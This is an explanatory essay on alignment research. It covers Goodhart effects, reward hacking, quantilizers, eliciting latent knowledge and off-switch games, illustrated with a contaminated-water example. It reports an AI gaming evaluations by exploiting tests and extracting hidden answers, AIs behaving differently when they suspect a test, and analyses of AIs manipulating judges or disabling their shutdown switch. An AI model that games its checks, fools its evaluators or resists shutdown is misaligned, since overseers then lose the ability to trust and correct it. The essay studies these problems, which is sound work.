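If the errors in judges' ratings are normally distributed, a plan with a very high rating is almost certainly sound. But if the errors are heavy-tailed, a very high rating is weaker evidence that a plan is sound than a fairly high one, because it probably results from a huge error.

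In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this, assuming that the errors are independent of value. If the errors have a much heavier tail than value does, then as the required rating rises, the expected value of the states that reach it falls back to the average for all states, so the search achieves nothing. If the errors have a tail thinner than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the expected value rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues note that their model also describes an AI that picks at random among acceptable states. Random choice therefore offers no protection if the threshold is extreme and the errors have heavy tails.

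Under this result, extreme ratings are useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, look for cases where they do harm. Suppose value has a ceiling and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected options first rises, then drops sharply to where it began. Among the top-rated options, better ones tend to have lower ratings. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds some level tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to that level. A bad option needs a bigger error than a good one to reach the top group, so its rating tends to overshoot the cutoff by more.

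El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how selective one can be when errors have heavy tails. If ratings and value have a correlation of 0.99, choosing from a narrower group than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If value has a heavier tail than the errors do, however, the highest ratings mostly go to states that are excellent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart.

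These results assume that the size of an error does not depend on how good the state is. Siren worlds violate that assumption, because only a bad world can have serious flaws hidden from the judges. At the water plant, the judges' errors are −2 for A, 0 for B and C, and +19 for D. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of value, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected value of the selected state falls without limit. Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only states of ordinary value have errors, so nearly all the highest ratings go to those states.

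A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how large the loss can be even when a measure looks reliable. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The designers choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a measure of user satisfaction that underestimates this effect. The measure's correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. The best version has a true score of 56,539, but the version rated highest by the measure has a true score of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems.

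### Over-optimised reward models

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model against a reward model, which is a learned judge M. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that as they optimised harder, the reward model's score kept rising, while true performance peaked and then declined. "True performance" meant the score from a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human judges. The experiment therefore shows how the scores of two learned models diverged, and is only indirect evidence of what people would have thought of the answers.

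The water plant behaves similarly under a simple model of optimisation that Cross and colleagues use. Each state starts with some probability. The AI multiplies it by e^(k × rating), where k represents the AI's power to optimise, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four states start equally likely and the AI uses the judges' ratings, the averages are as follows.

| Optimising power k | Average rating J | Average true value V |
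|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | −1.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 8.6 | −4.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | −9.9 |

A little optimisation moves probability away from C, which the judges rate correctly. More optimisation moves probability from A and B to D. Someone who saw only the ratings would see steady improvement.

Developers usually try to prevent this by penalising the trained model for behaving differently from the original one. They subtract β × KL from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. For example, if a model used to give an answer half the time and now always gives it, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

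Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the original model's answers by 1,000 points. If training makes such answers appear once in a thousand times, the average reward rises by about 1 point, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. Rarer answers with larger errors could produce the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. A model could therefore get a very high reward while behaving almost exactly as before and being no more useful.

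They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by collecting ratings of tens of thousands of text sequences. Most of the ratings were consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text that one of the models would overrate. If 1% of a language model's outputs were the highest-rated text from this search, its KL divergence would be about 13, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

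This is only partly reassuring. Light-tailed errors should prevent over-optimisation only if they are also independent of value, and Gao and colleagues did observe over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on value. For example, text that exploits a flaw in the reward model may also have features that people dislike. They add that a better search might have found heavy tails.

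An AI system's score on software tasks can depend heavily on whether evaluators notice when it passes by breaking the rules or exploiting the test. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model often passed by exploiting flaws in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

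| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities, and it warns that how often a model cheats can depend on how its instructions are worded. But METR had to look at how the model had passed to get its lowest figure, because an automatic score would have counted every undetected cheat as a success, just as the judges at the water plant count D as one.

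### Searching less

If a thorough search is likely to find the worst mistakes in the ratings, one response is to search less thoroughly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* supports this with two theorems. The first is that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect measure of what people want, unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about what they want. The second is that, even with little of this information, there is some measure for which a sufficiently constrained agent would improve on the present. One participant in the discussion of Armstrong's argument was horrified by this kind of remedy, because it amounts to pursuing the wrong goal less effectively.

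Suppose the engineers at the water plant write draft plans, of which 10% lead to A, 80% to B and just under 10% to C. One in 10,000 leads to D, because of a software fault that freezes the display on perfect figures. The AI can't tell which plans have the fault, but it knows how the judges would rate each outcome.

If the AI draws 50 drafts at random and uses the one with the highest rating, it ends up in A about 99% of the time and in D about 0.5% of the time. The average value is 9.9. If it draws 100,000 drafts, at least one will almost certainly lead to D, and the AI will choose it. Armstrong made the same point about worlds. If one random world in 10^100 were acceptable and one in 10^120 were a siren or marketing world, a search through 10^102 worlds would almost certainly include an acceptable world and no siren or marketing worlds, but nobody knows the real proportions.

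A satisficer, which stops once it finds something good enough, doesn't need to know them so exactly. If the AI draws drafts one at a time and accepts the first whose outcome the judges would rate at 5 or more, it ends up in D about one time in 9,000. It usually stops at B, so the average value is only 6.4. One commenter suggested this rule, and Armstrong agreed it was better than choosing the best of a random sample.

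This rule is safe because so few of the engineers' plans are deceptive. An AI that invents its own plans may have no source of plans that are so rarely deceptive. In 2022, the researcher Alex Turner argued that even a random choice among all highly rated plans could be disastrous. A long plan to persuade people step by step must get many details right, whereas a plan to build another AI that does the persuading might be short. Turner thinks there could be far more plans of the second kind, because the remaining steps are free to vary.

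Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is designed to take account of where plans come from. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her proposal, gives the example of a maximiser that is told to win money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option if it came from some trusted source. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an exact definition. The designers choose a fraction q. The AI finds the rating that options exceed with probability at most q under the base distribution, then picks among the options above that rating in proportion to their original probabilities. If the base distribution consists of human demonstrations, the AI imitates only the best of them.

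At the plant, the drafts can serve as the base distribution. If ties are split so that the AI chooses from exactly a fraction q of the drafts, the results depend on q as follows.

| Fraction q | Chance of D | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates the engineers) | 0.01% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.98 |
| 1% | 1% | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 100% | −10 |

Quantilizing makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. According to *when to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected rating for a given limit on this factor. It is therefore the best method when designers know that the base distribution is fairly safe but not which of its options are harmful.

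*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. It also raises several problems. Someone has to supply a trustworthy base distribution and choose q. A smaller q may seem to improve results until the system suddenly fails, as it does in the last row of the table. A quantilizer has no particular reason to use the same method in a new AI it builds.

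The risk also grows when the AI acts repeatedly. If it chooses a new plan every day with q at 10%, it has about a 67% chance of picking D at least once in three years, compared with about 10% if it imitated the engineers.

Armstrong also suggests limiting the options. Suppose people must make 25 yes-or-no decisions that could shape the future, such as whether to switch on each of 25 AI systems. There are 2^25 possible combinations, or about 33 million. Armstrong thinks such a short list is unlikely to contain a marketing world, but quite likely to contain an acceptable one, because people chose the decisions for their importance. This fails if one of the 25 systems is itself trying to maximise approval. A commenter suggested that realistic options might be safer because people usually work towards futures they want. Futures that could plausibly result from human decisions therefore already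 reflect human values to some extent, so the list contains information about value that the ratings lack.

Designers could also cap the ratings. If every rating above 5 counts as 5, then A, B and D are tied, and the AI has no reason to prefer D. Cross and colleagues prove a related result about an AI that aims for the highest-valued state. If people regard 100 states as perfect, and their values include at least two other levels, the AI must be wrong about at least 101 states, rather than one, before optimisation is certain to lead to the worst outcome. But a cap also discards real differences. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI trading shares with capped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

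Another proposal is to subtract a margin for uncertainty from each rating, so that the AI prefers states it can assess with confidence. If it gave D a margin of 10 points and A a margin of 2, their ratings would become −1 and 6. This works only if the AI already recognises that its rating for D is less reliable, because subtracting the same amount from both would leave D with the higher rating.

### Aiming at the evaluation itself

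Turner thinks these remedies address the wrong problem. He thinks designers should not build an AI whose goal is to find plans that the evaluator rates highly. Such an AI has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and the designers must then hope that the evaluator is not fooled by what a search they set up themselves finds.

He illustrates this with two children whose mothers both want them to work hard and behave well. One child comes to care about hard work and good behaviour, and the other about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first, the two act alike. As the second child learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives her son better marks when he spends time near that teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time there. If he became superintelligent, he could look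 for an argument so persuasive that she would give him the highest possible mark for anything. The first child has no reason to look for such an argument, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

Turner argues that an AI that aimed for high marks at making diamonds, petting dogs or planting flowers would also search for plans that exploit the marking, so the problem doesn't come from the complexity of human values. The same thing can happen if the evaluator is only a calculation inside the AI, such as a prediction of what humanity would say about each possible future.

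Checking a plan is often easier than producing one, so some people expect the evaluator to keep up with the planner. Turner replies that this advantage disappears if the planner knows how the evaluator works and chooses a plan to get past it. He doubts that making both more capable would help.

Another reply is that developers can use evaluations to train an AI without making high evaluations its goal. Turner accepts this. He objects to what the trained AI aims for, which does not rule out training on human feedback. But developers would need to know which goal the training had produced, and at the water plant they could find out only from a case like D.

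The most serious difficulty for Turner is that even an AI with the right goal has to estimate which plans will achieve it. If it searches through enough plans, it will tend to pick one whose results it has overestimated. Turner's own list of failures includes an AI that values diamonds but searches for whatever most strongly activates its internal concept of a diamond. He answers that an agent doesn't have to search so exhaustively. A person choosing among three research projects may underrate the best one because they considered it in a bad mood, but this mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

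Turner's solution therefore also relies on limited search. An AI that cared about the water would reject D, but if it searched enough plans, it could still choose one that contaminated the water in a way its model of the plant left out.

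## What are the risks of an AI that models its judges?

A more accurate learned judge M helps the AI at the water plant better predict what people will approve. But an accurate model also contains information about where judges look, what they overlook and what reassures them. Some researchers therefore argue that developers should look for useful AI systems that contain as little information about people as possible.

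### The case against human models

In 2019, Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave several reasons to be cautious about what they call human models. These include models of people's preferences, learned from their choices or approval, and systems that imitate other parts of human thinking. Kumar and Garrabrant draw a distinction close to the one between V and J, and place human models on the side of J.

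Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern is that audits become less independent. For example, a city might want an AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers run the AI in isolation on data about an imaginary city, then on stranger data, and get reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should trust these designs depends partly on whether the AI models people. If it has a detailed model of tunnels and timetables but no model of the engineers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it also has a detailed model of human approval, the design may look good because it suits the people checking it.

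Suppose half of the AI's designs are sound, and the engineers approve all of those. If they catch 90% of the faulty designs, 91% of the designs they approve are sound. If they catch only 20% because the AI models their habits, the figure falls to 56%. The engineers do the same amount of checking in both cases and may feel equally confident.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. When students study past exam papers instead of the subject, their scores show how well they pass tests rather than how well they know the subject, and the higher the score, the less it shows about their knowledge.

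Leaving people out of the AI's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When engineers reject a flawed design, they usually change the system and try again, and each new attempt is another chance for them to miss a flaw. If every design were flawed and the engineers caught 90% of them, there would still be a 65% chance that they approved a flawed design within ten attempts. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying than an AI that uses predicted approval in its own search, because engineers make far fewer attempts.

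Their next concern is bugs. Even with a correct theory of how to build a safe AI, programmers may implement it wrongly, so it would be better if systems that differ slightly from the intended design were safe too. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the very worst outcomes are more likely if the AI has learned about people, because those outcomes depend on that information. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

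- **Wrongly encoded values.** A misplaced minus sign might make an AI minimise what it should maximise. An AI built to solve puzzles would then leave them unsolved. An AI that used the judges' ratings at the water plant would aim for C, the state they rate lowest, and one with a full model of what people care about could aim for something far worse.
- **Manipulation.** If an AI does something people would disapprove of, a good psychological model makes it easier to predict how they will respond and what they will miss.
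- **Threats.** If an AI cares about the town's residents, someone could threaten to harm them unless the AI hands over control of the plant. The threat would have no force against an AI that was indifferent to them.

To predict a person in enough detail, an AI might have to run a computation that shares whatever makes people matter morally, such as the ability to feel pain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such simulated beings "mind crime". Hibbard's design would be especially exposed to this risk because it uses models of present-day people to rate imagined futures. With 10,000 residents and 1,000 possible futures, it would calculate ten million reactions, including reactions to terrible futures.

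The model might also contain an unexpected agent. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may develop a part that pursues its own goals, which may not be the ones its designers intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think this is only slightly more likely in systems that model people than in other systems.

None of these risks follows from modelling people alone. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the last two depend more heavily on the claim that an AI which models human preferences is more likely to simulate something human-like.

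| Risk | What it requires besides a model of people |
|---|---|
| Less independent audits | Something selects the AI's proposals for approval, and bad proposals can look good |
| Wrongly encoded values | A bug makes the AI pursue a harmful objective that depends on the model |
| Manipulation | The AI has a goal that manipulation would serve, and a way to influence people |
| Threats | The AI cares about people, and someone else can exploit this |
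| Simulated minds | The right computation is enough for moral status, and the AI's predictions are detailed enough |
| Unexpected agents | Part of the model pursues its own goals and can affect what the AI does |

The loss of independence requires the weakest assumptions. An AI with a good model of its auditors has information about the audit, and AI developers routinely select systems for approval. Manipulation requires much stronger assumptions, because an AI can predict a judge's mistake without having any reason to cause it.

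### Two ways to learn from the same labels

Labels on states A, B and C don't show whether the judges care about the water or the display, so an AI could learn from them either to predict what the judges would say or to report what is true. The table shows each answer, with its rating in brackets.

| State | Predicts the judges | Reports the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | Acceptable (8) | Acceptable (10) |
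| B (mediocre but safe) | Acceptable (6) | Acceptable (6) |
| C (contaminated, accurate display) | Unacceptable (−10) | Unacceptable (−10) |
| D (contaminated, perfect figures) | Acceptable (9) | Unacceptable (−10) |

An AI that plans with the first column will accept D, and an AI that plans with the second will reject it. The judges can't add a correct label for D, because they don't know that the water was contaminated.

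*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made this problem the centre of a research programme at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In the paper's example, an AI operates a vault with a diamond inside. The AI predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted video. Some sequences would leave the diamond on its pedestal, while others would let a thief take it but make the camera still show it there, so the two videos could be identical.

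To predict the video correctly in the second case, the AI's model has to represent the tampering in some way. In this sense, the AI has knowledge that people lack. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report what its model represents about things people can't observe. If the AI reliably answered "no" when asked whether a misleading video showed what was really happening, people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

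Christiano and colleagues also consider adding more cameras and sensors, and think having many independent ones would be sensible. But they don't want to rely on this, because it may fail once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough. They also think people would be in a dangerous position if they had to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

A natural first attempt is to add a reporter, a component that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions. People train it on situations simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer harder questions honestly. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible because the AI has already worked out what is going on, so the reporter only has to put it into words. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator. The alternative is a human simulator, which works out what a person would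 conclude from the video.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's contest announcement, explains the difference using two models of the world, the AI's and a person's. Each contains many variables, only some of which people can observe. A direct translator finds the variables in the AI's model that correspond to the diamond in the person's model. A human simulator translates only the observations, then fills in everything else as a person would. ELK seems particularly hard when the two models describe the world in very different terms, because the translation may then be complicated while simulating the person remains fairly simple.

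### Attempts to favour the truth

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited proposals for training methods that would produce direct translators. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed by then. ARC then gave a new counterexample for each main group of proposals, so a prize did not mean that a method solved the problem.

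Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator must give the same answer about any two situations that look the same, while a direct translator can tell them apart. But a reporter can vary its answers without tracking the truth, by picking at random among the possibilities a person would consider plausible.

Another proposal was to require small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. A series of faults at the water plant might each let in dirty water for half as long as the one before, until one is too short to appear on the display. The truth about the water would hardly have changed, but a reporter that predicts the judges would switch from "dirty" to "clean". Developers could penalise such jumps if they could measure how much the world had changed. They might try measuring the change in the AI's internal state instead,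 but ARC points out that a tiny change there can represent a large change in the world. If the AI stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" can reverse one of them.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the AI's own model. An AI with too little information can be honest but wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. This suggests that developers could teach honesty by rewarding correct answers.

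They then prove two results about where this fails, both for an evaluator (a person or a machine) that rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess.

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn the pattern behind them, every AI that performs optimally will predict the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an AI that predicts the evaluator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among AIs that perform optimally in training.

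The first result applies even to state A at the water plant, which the judges slightly underrate because of harmless blemishes in the figures. If the developers reward the AI for matching the ratings exactly, an AI that has learned how judges react to blemishes will do better than one that reports the true value. If the judges only label states "acceptable" or "unacceptable", they make no mistake about A, B or C. The second result then applies, and the AI might learn either rule.

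Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict the engineer's label rather than whether the code is correct. The two would differ only for code whose faults the engineer couldn't find.

The title of their paper is stronger than its conclusion. The second result shows that a certain kind of training can't guarantee honesty, but not how often it would fail. A training method might favour direct translation because it is easier to learn, or developers might look inside the AI as well as at its answers. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the mismatch between models that ARC considers especially difficult.

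Several methods look inside language models. One is the linear probe, a simple formula that calculates a score from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model produces while processing text. Researchers can train a probe on easy statements with known answers and then apply it to hard ones. They can also train it without answers, by looking for a score that is high for a statement and low for its opposite.

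Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such probes and methods that use only prompts. In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. The experimenters then chose one of the solutions at random and added a remark that some character agreed with it. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually by less than 2.

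The first of these results matters most for ELK, because the methods were partly detecting what someone believed instead of what was true. Canavan and colleagues found the same kind of mistake with political statements. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy.

A water plant would also have very few examples of states like D. To study this problem, Canavan and colleagues trained methods on sequences of computer commands that were all or almost all safe, then measured how often each method ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger was right more than 75% of the time. It reached 87% with a large language model but only 67% with a smaller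 one.

These experiments used Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, and did not cover methods that retrain the whole model, so other methods or newer models may do better. But Canavan and colleagues point out that such methods are most useful where nobody has the right answers. If a method fails there, people may not notice until the failure causes serious harm.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements made under worse and better oversight, and telling it how good the oversight was for each. When using the model, developers would ask it for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. At the water plant, some judgements might come from judges who saw only the display, some from judges who also read the sensor logs, and some from judges who had laboratory test results.

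The proposal relies on evidence that language models contain more knowledge than their answers show. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. The proposal would also give the AI a reason to represent the difference between what judges believe with little information and with more. But no label would come from an ideal evaluator, so the AI would have to extrapolate. It might learn to report the truth, or to predict what judges with a laboratory test would say, including any mistakes they would still make.

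### Can a useful AI do without a model of people?

Developers who can't be sure that a model of the judges produces true reports might leave people out of the AI's model for safety. One difficulty is that a useful goal contains information about people. Picking one goal out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers, and an AI has vastly more possible goals than that. An instruction to avoid large side effects supplies only a few of the answers needed. An AI with enough answers to do what people want in complicated situations already has a fairly good model of people, even if nobody intended to build one.

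Kumar and Garrabrant accept much of this. A transit system is for human passengers, so it is hard to state the task without describing them. Puzzles also contain some information about the people who designed them. Even if an AI could prove theorems or build things atom by atom without any knowledge of people, someone would still have to work out how to use it to make the future better. They add that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at some tasks.

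Oversight also gives an AI information about people. A laboratory can score an AI on the purity of the water without revealing much about people, but an engineer who reads the AI's reasoning and comments on each step reveals far more, including how engineers think and what they object to. Debate and recursive reward modelling both rely on this kind of feedback. Developers who stop using it lose a way of noticing when the AI gets good results by unacceptable means, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

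Which risk to accept depends partly on the task. If an AI's task is to predict how a protein folds, most of its information about people might come from comments on its reasoning, so avoiding those comments would greatly reduce what it learns about people. An AI that sells things has to model people anyway, so avoiding the comments would hardly help.

The claim that modelling people is close to manipulating them is also open to dispute. A police department might train a simple model to predict which crimes it will solve, so that detectives can spend their time on those. The model would not be close to committing the perfect crime, because it has no goal that a crime would serve and no way to commit one.

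This is a good answer if "close" means that a system might suddenly change from one activity to the other. But "close" can also mean that inspectors would struggle to tell the two activities apart. If an AI is supposed to think only about chemistry, any sign that it is thinking about people is a warning. Even if manipulation is unlikely, inspectors have a much harder task when the AI is supposed to think about people in order to help them, because they have to distinguish that from thinking about people in order to manipulate them.

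An AI built without models of people might not stay ignorant of them. If it pursues goals in the world, it may need money, materials or computing power, which people control. That would give it a reason to learn about people, and if it is intelligent enough, it could do so quickly. Avoiding human models therefore seems a better safeguard for a moderately capable AI with a narrow task than for one that far surpasses us.

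### When the AI has already learned about people

Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in an artificial virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. Leading AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including people's arguments, advice and accounts of their own mistakes.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is strong evidence of an ability that would make manipulation easier, but it isn't evidence that AI systems are inclined to manipulate their judges. It also doesn't show how much of their success came from modelling the listener, since an AI can also produce relevant facts faster than a person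 can.

There is also evidence that AI systems recognise when people are testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information a user would want. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

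But the model often wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers, that it might be in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The drop to 0.4% may therefore overstate how much the training improves the model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test.

This is a form of the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described for audits. If an AI behaves better when it recognises a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. This can happen even if the AI has no plan to deceive anyone and has only learned that different behaviour suits different situations.

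It is too late for these systems to avoid human models altogether. Kumar and Garrabrant thought developers should decide early whether to model people, and then do it either very well or not at all. Their advice still applies to specialised systems. For example, the AI at the water plant could choose the dose of disinfectant using a program trained only on chemical data. A language model could explain the choice to the residents without controlling the dose.

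Even when an AI already has a general model of people, developers can try to keep a particular audit independent. As of September 2026, OpenAI hid its models' chains of thought from the automated graders that score the models. If a grader could see the reasoning, it might reward reasoning that looked good, and training would then teach the model to produce reasoning that looks good to the grader. A grader that sees only the result can't reward the model for this, so the chain of thought remains more useful to anyone who later reads it to look for misconduct.

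This protects the chain of thought from one source of pressure, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is complete or accurate. The model still has general knowledge of what people like to read, and training on results can also change the reasoning that leads to them.

The water plant could follow the same principle by sending samples from randomly chosen taps to an outside laboratory and keeping the results out of the AI's training. Testing the water would expose D, whatever the display showed. But if the engineers retrained the AI after every failed test and stopped as soon as it passed, they would select for an AI that passes the laboratory's tests, and contamination that those tests don't cover could remain.

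## Will an AI that learns from its judges let them switch it off?

Suppose an outside laboratory finds bacteria in the town's water while the display still shows perfect figures, so the engineers want to switch the AI off. An AI with a fixed goal usually has a reason to stop them because, as Russell points out, it can do more towards the goal if it keeps running.

Value learning might remove this reason. If an AI is trying to do what people want but is unsure what that is, it could take the engineers' decision to switch it off as evidence that its plan is bad, and it would then have no reason to carry on.

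### Letting a person decide

Researchers study this idea with assistance games, in which a person and an AI share one utility function but only the person knows what it is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles from Russell behind these games: the AI's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

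Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this framework to a robot with an off switch. The robot has a plan and three options:

- It can act at once, which includes disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell a person about the plan and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, because the person knows what the plan is worth and the robot doesn't.

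Suppose the AI at the water plant has a plan to change how it treats the water. It assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the residents and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI defers to someone who always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

If the person errs with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e. The AI therefore defers if e is below 0.4. Once it is 95% sure of the plan, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it defers only if e is below 0.05.

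| AI's confidence in the plan | Value of acting | Value of deferring, no errors | Value of deferring, 10% errors | AI defers if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 1% |

With these payoffs, an AI that favours its plan defers if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong about the plan.

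Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person never errs, deferring to them is at least as good for the AI as carrying out its plan or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. An AI that is certain about the plan gains nothing by deferring, and is willing to do so only if the person always decides correctly.

The person's decision must also depend on how good the plan is. If someone pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1 point at 60% confidence, and the AI would do better to disable the switch.

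To model people who make mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person is noisily rational when choosing between the plan and shutdown. If the AI's beliefs about the plan's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the AI's best alternative is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the plan gets better, and C is the probability that the person overrules the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain, and less when the person's decisions are more random. For example, it would be irresponsible to give an unaccompanied toddler an off switch for the autonomous car driving them to preschool, because it is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

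In this model, serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. But the judges always approve state D, which is as bad as any state of the plant. If the AI's plan leads to A with probability 0.6 and to D otherwise, judges who see only the display will let it go ahead either way. Deferring is then worth 2, the same as acting. The AI therefore has no reason to disable the switch, but the switch doesn't protect anyone from D.

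Designers might make the AI more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the AI became more willing to defer but less useful. The loss was greater when the AI had more plans to choose from.

### Fully updated deference

An AI may not stay uncertain for long. Four observations, each twice as likely if its plan is good as if it is bad, would raise its confidence that the plan is good from 60% to 96%. If the person errs 10% of the time, the AI would defer to them at 60% confidence but disable the switch at 96%.

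An AI might even disable its switch before learning what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their model the person's decision is the only source of information about what people want. If there are other sources, an AI may have an incentive to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Suppose the AI at the water plant could study the residents for a month and then judge the plan correctly 95% of the time. At 60% confidence, this would be worth 6 − 10 × 0.05 = 5.5, while deferring to a person who errs 10% of the time would be worth 5.

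Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned all it can from people, its uncertainty gives it no further reason to defer to them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so learning more about people won't make it reconsider the paperclips.

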